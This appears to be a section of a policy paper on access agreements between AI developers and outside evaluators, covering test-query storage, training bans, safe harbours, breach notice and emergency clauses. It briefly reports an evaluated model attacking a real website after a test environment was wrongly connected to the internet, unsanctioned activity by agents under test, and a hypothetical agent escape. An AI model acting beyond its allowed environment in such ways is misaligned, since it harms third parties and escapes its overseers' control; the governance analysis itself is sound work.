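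According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, as well as control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results. SecureBio lists its ban on training as an additional practice, which suggests that AEF-1 has no such ban. SecureBio also withholds the solutions to its private evaluations from developers, gives them only summary statistics, and reserves the right to decline a test if the protections are inadequate. It shares a holdout set of tasks with nobody. But if it runs those tasks through a developer's API, protecting them also requires a rule on storage by the developer.

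There is a reasonable case for leaving these matters to contracts, because a developer may want more control over a model without safeguards than over a public one, and a strict rule against storing queries might lead it to withhold the riskier model. But a contract reflects each side's bargaining power as well as the risk. A legal minimum with room for exceptions would keep most of the flexibility of contracts, and Appendix 3.5 comes fairly close to this.

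### Safe harbours

Evaluators who probe a model for weaknesses risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour. In the best-known proposal, Longpre and colleagues (2024) ask developers to protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits and account suspensions.

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* bars signatories from "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, seriously endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

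A safe harbour limits how a developer can punish an evaluator, but it doesn't stop the developer from reading the evaluator's queries. It may encourage developers to read more of them, because evaluators are protected only if they follow the rules, and developers may want to check that they do. It is unclear whether a suspension counts as retaliation if an automated filter imposed it on an account that wasn't identified as an evaluator's. Developers could avoid this problem by registering evaluators' accounts in advance and having a person review any suspension within a few hours.

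### Terms an access agreement would need

A good starting point for a storage clause is the rule in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* that the developer keeps nothing without express permission. The agreement should list the places where copies tend to survive, including caches, crash reports, backups, classifier results and the systems of any cloud company involved. It should also override the developer's general exceptions, such as those for flagged content.

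If the developer needs to read any test queries, the agreement can name the people who may do so and exclude anyone who trains models. The evaluator should receive a record of each access. NIST's rule against examining test data by hand is a useful precedent, because a ban on training alone would still let an engineer study the questions.

The clause on training should go further than SecureBio's ban and also prohibit writing imitations of the questions or using the questions to choose training data. A developer still needs to know what to fix, so the agreement could entitle it to a summary of the findings.

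Evaluators and developers should both have to report breaches quickly. OpenAI (2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute noticed its agents' unsanctioned activity on 28 July but told OpenAI six days later. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, so a slow evaluator also delays the official report. An agreement could require notice within 24 hours, whether an agent has escaped or the developer has accidentally logged the test.

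Agreements need a similar clause for court orders, because a court made OpenAI preserve its ordinary API logs in 2025. An excerpt from one of OpenAI's contracts already requires a recipient that must disclose confidential information to try to limit the disclosure and let the other party take part in the proceedings. Evaluators could ask OpenAI to accept the same duty for test queries.

Deletion is harder to prove. A signed statement gives some assurance, because anyone who knowingly signed a false one would be taking a personal risk. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, could also inspect the storage settings for another evaluator's account and search the logs for that evaluator's queries. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and the chief executives of Anthropic and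 OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues also mention an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties and to pay for an independent compliance audit each year. If a developer's published approach included a promise about test queries, the auditor might check whether the developer had kept it.

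The emergency clause should separate the power to stop a test from the power to read its queries. OpenAI describes a test by the security company Irregular in which the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model attacked the real website. In a case like this, the developer could suspend the account immediately without reading any of the queries. It could then ask the evaluator for the relevant records, and an arbitrator could release them if the evaluator didn't respond within, say, two hours. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on monitoring, stop conditions and notification.

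An evaluator should be able to tell the public if a developer refuses its terms. It needs to settle this before signing, because the contract excerpts OpenAI published treat the agreement's terms as confidential. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators a specific reason for denying a request. They also want evaluators to control their own reports, with developers able to remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. An evaluator could then report that it left out its biology test because the developer would not agree to delete the questions, and a regulator would know which risk nobody had independently tested.
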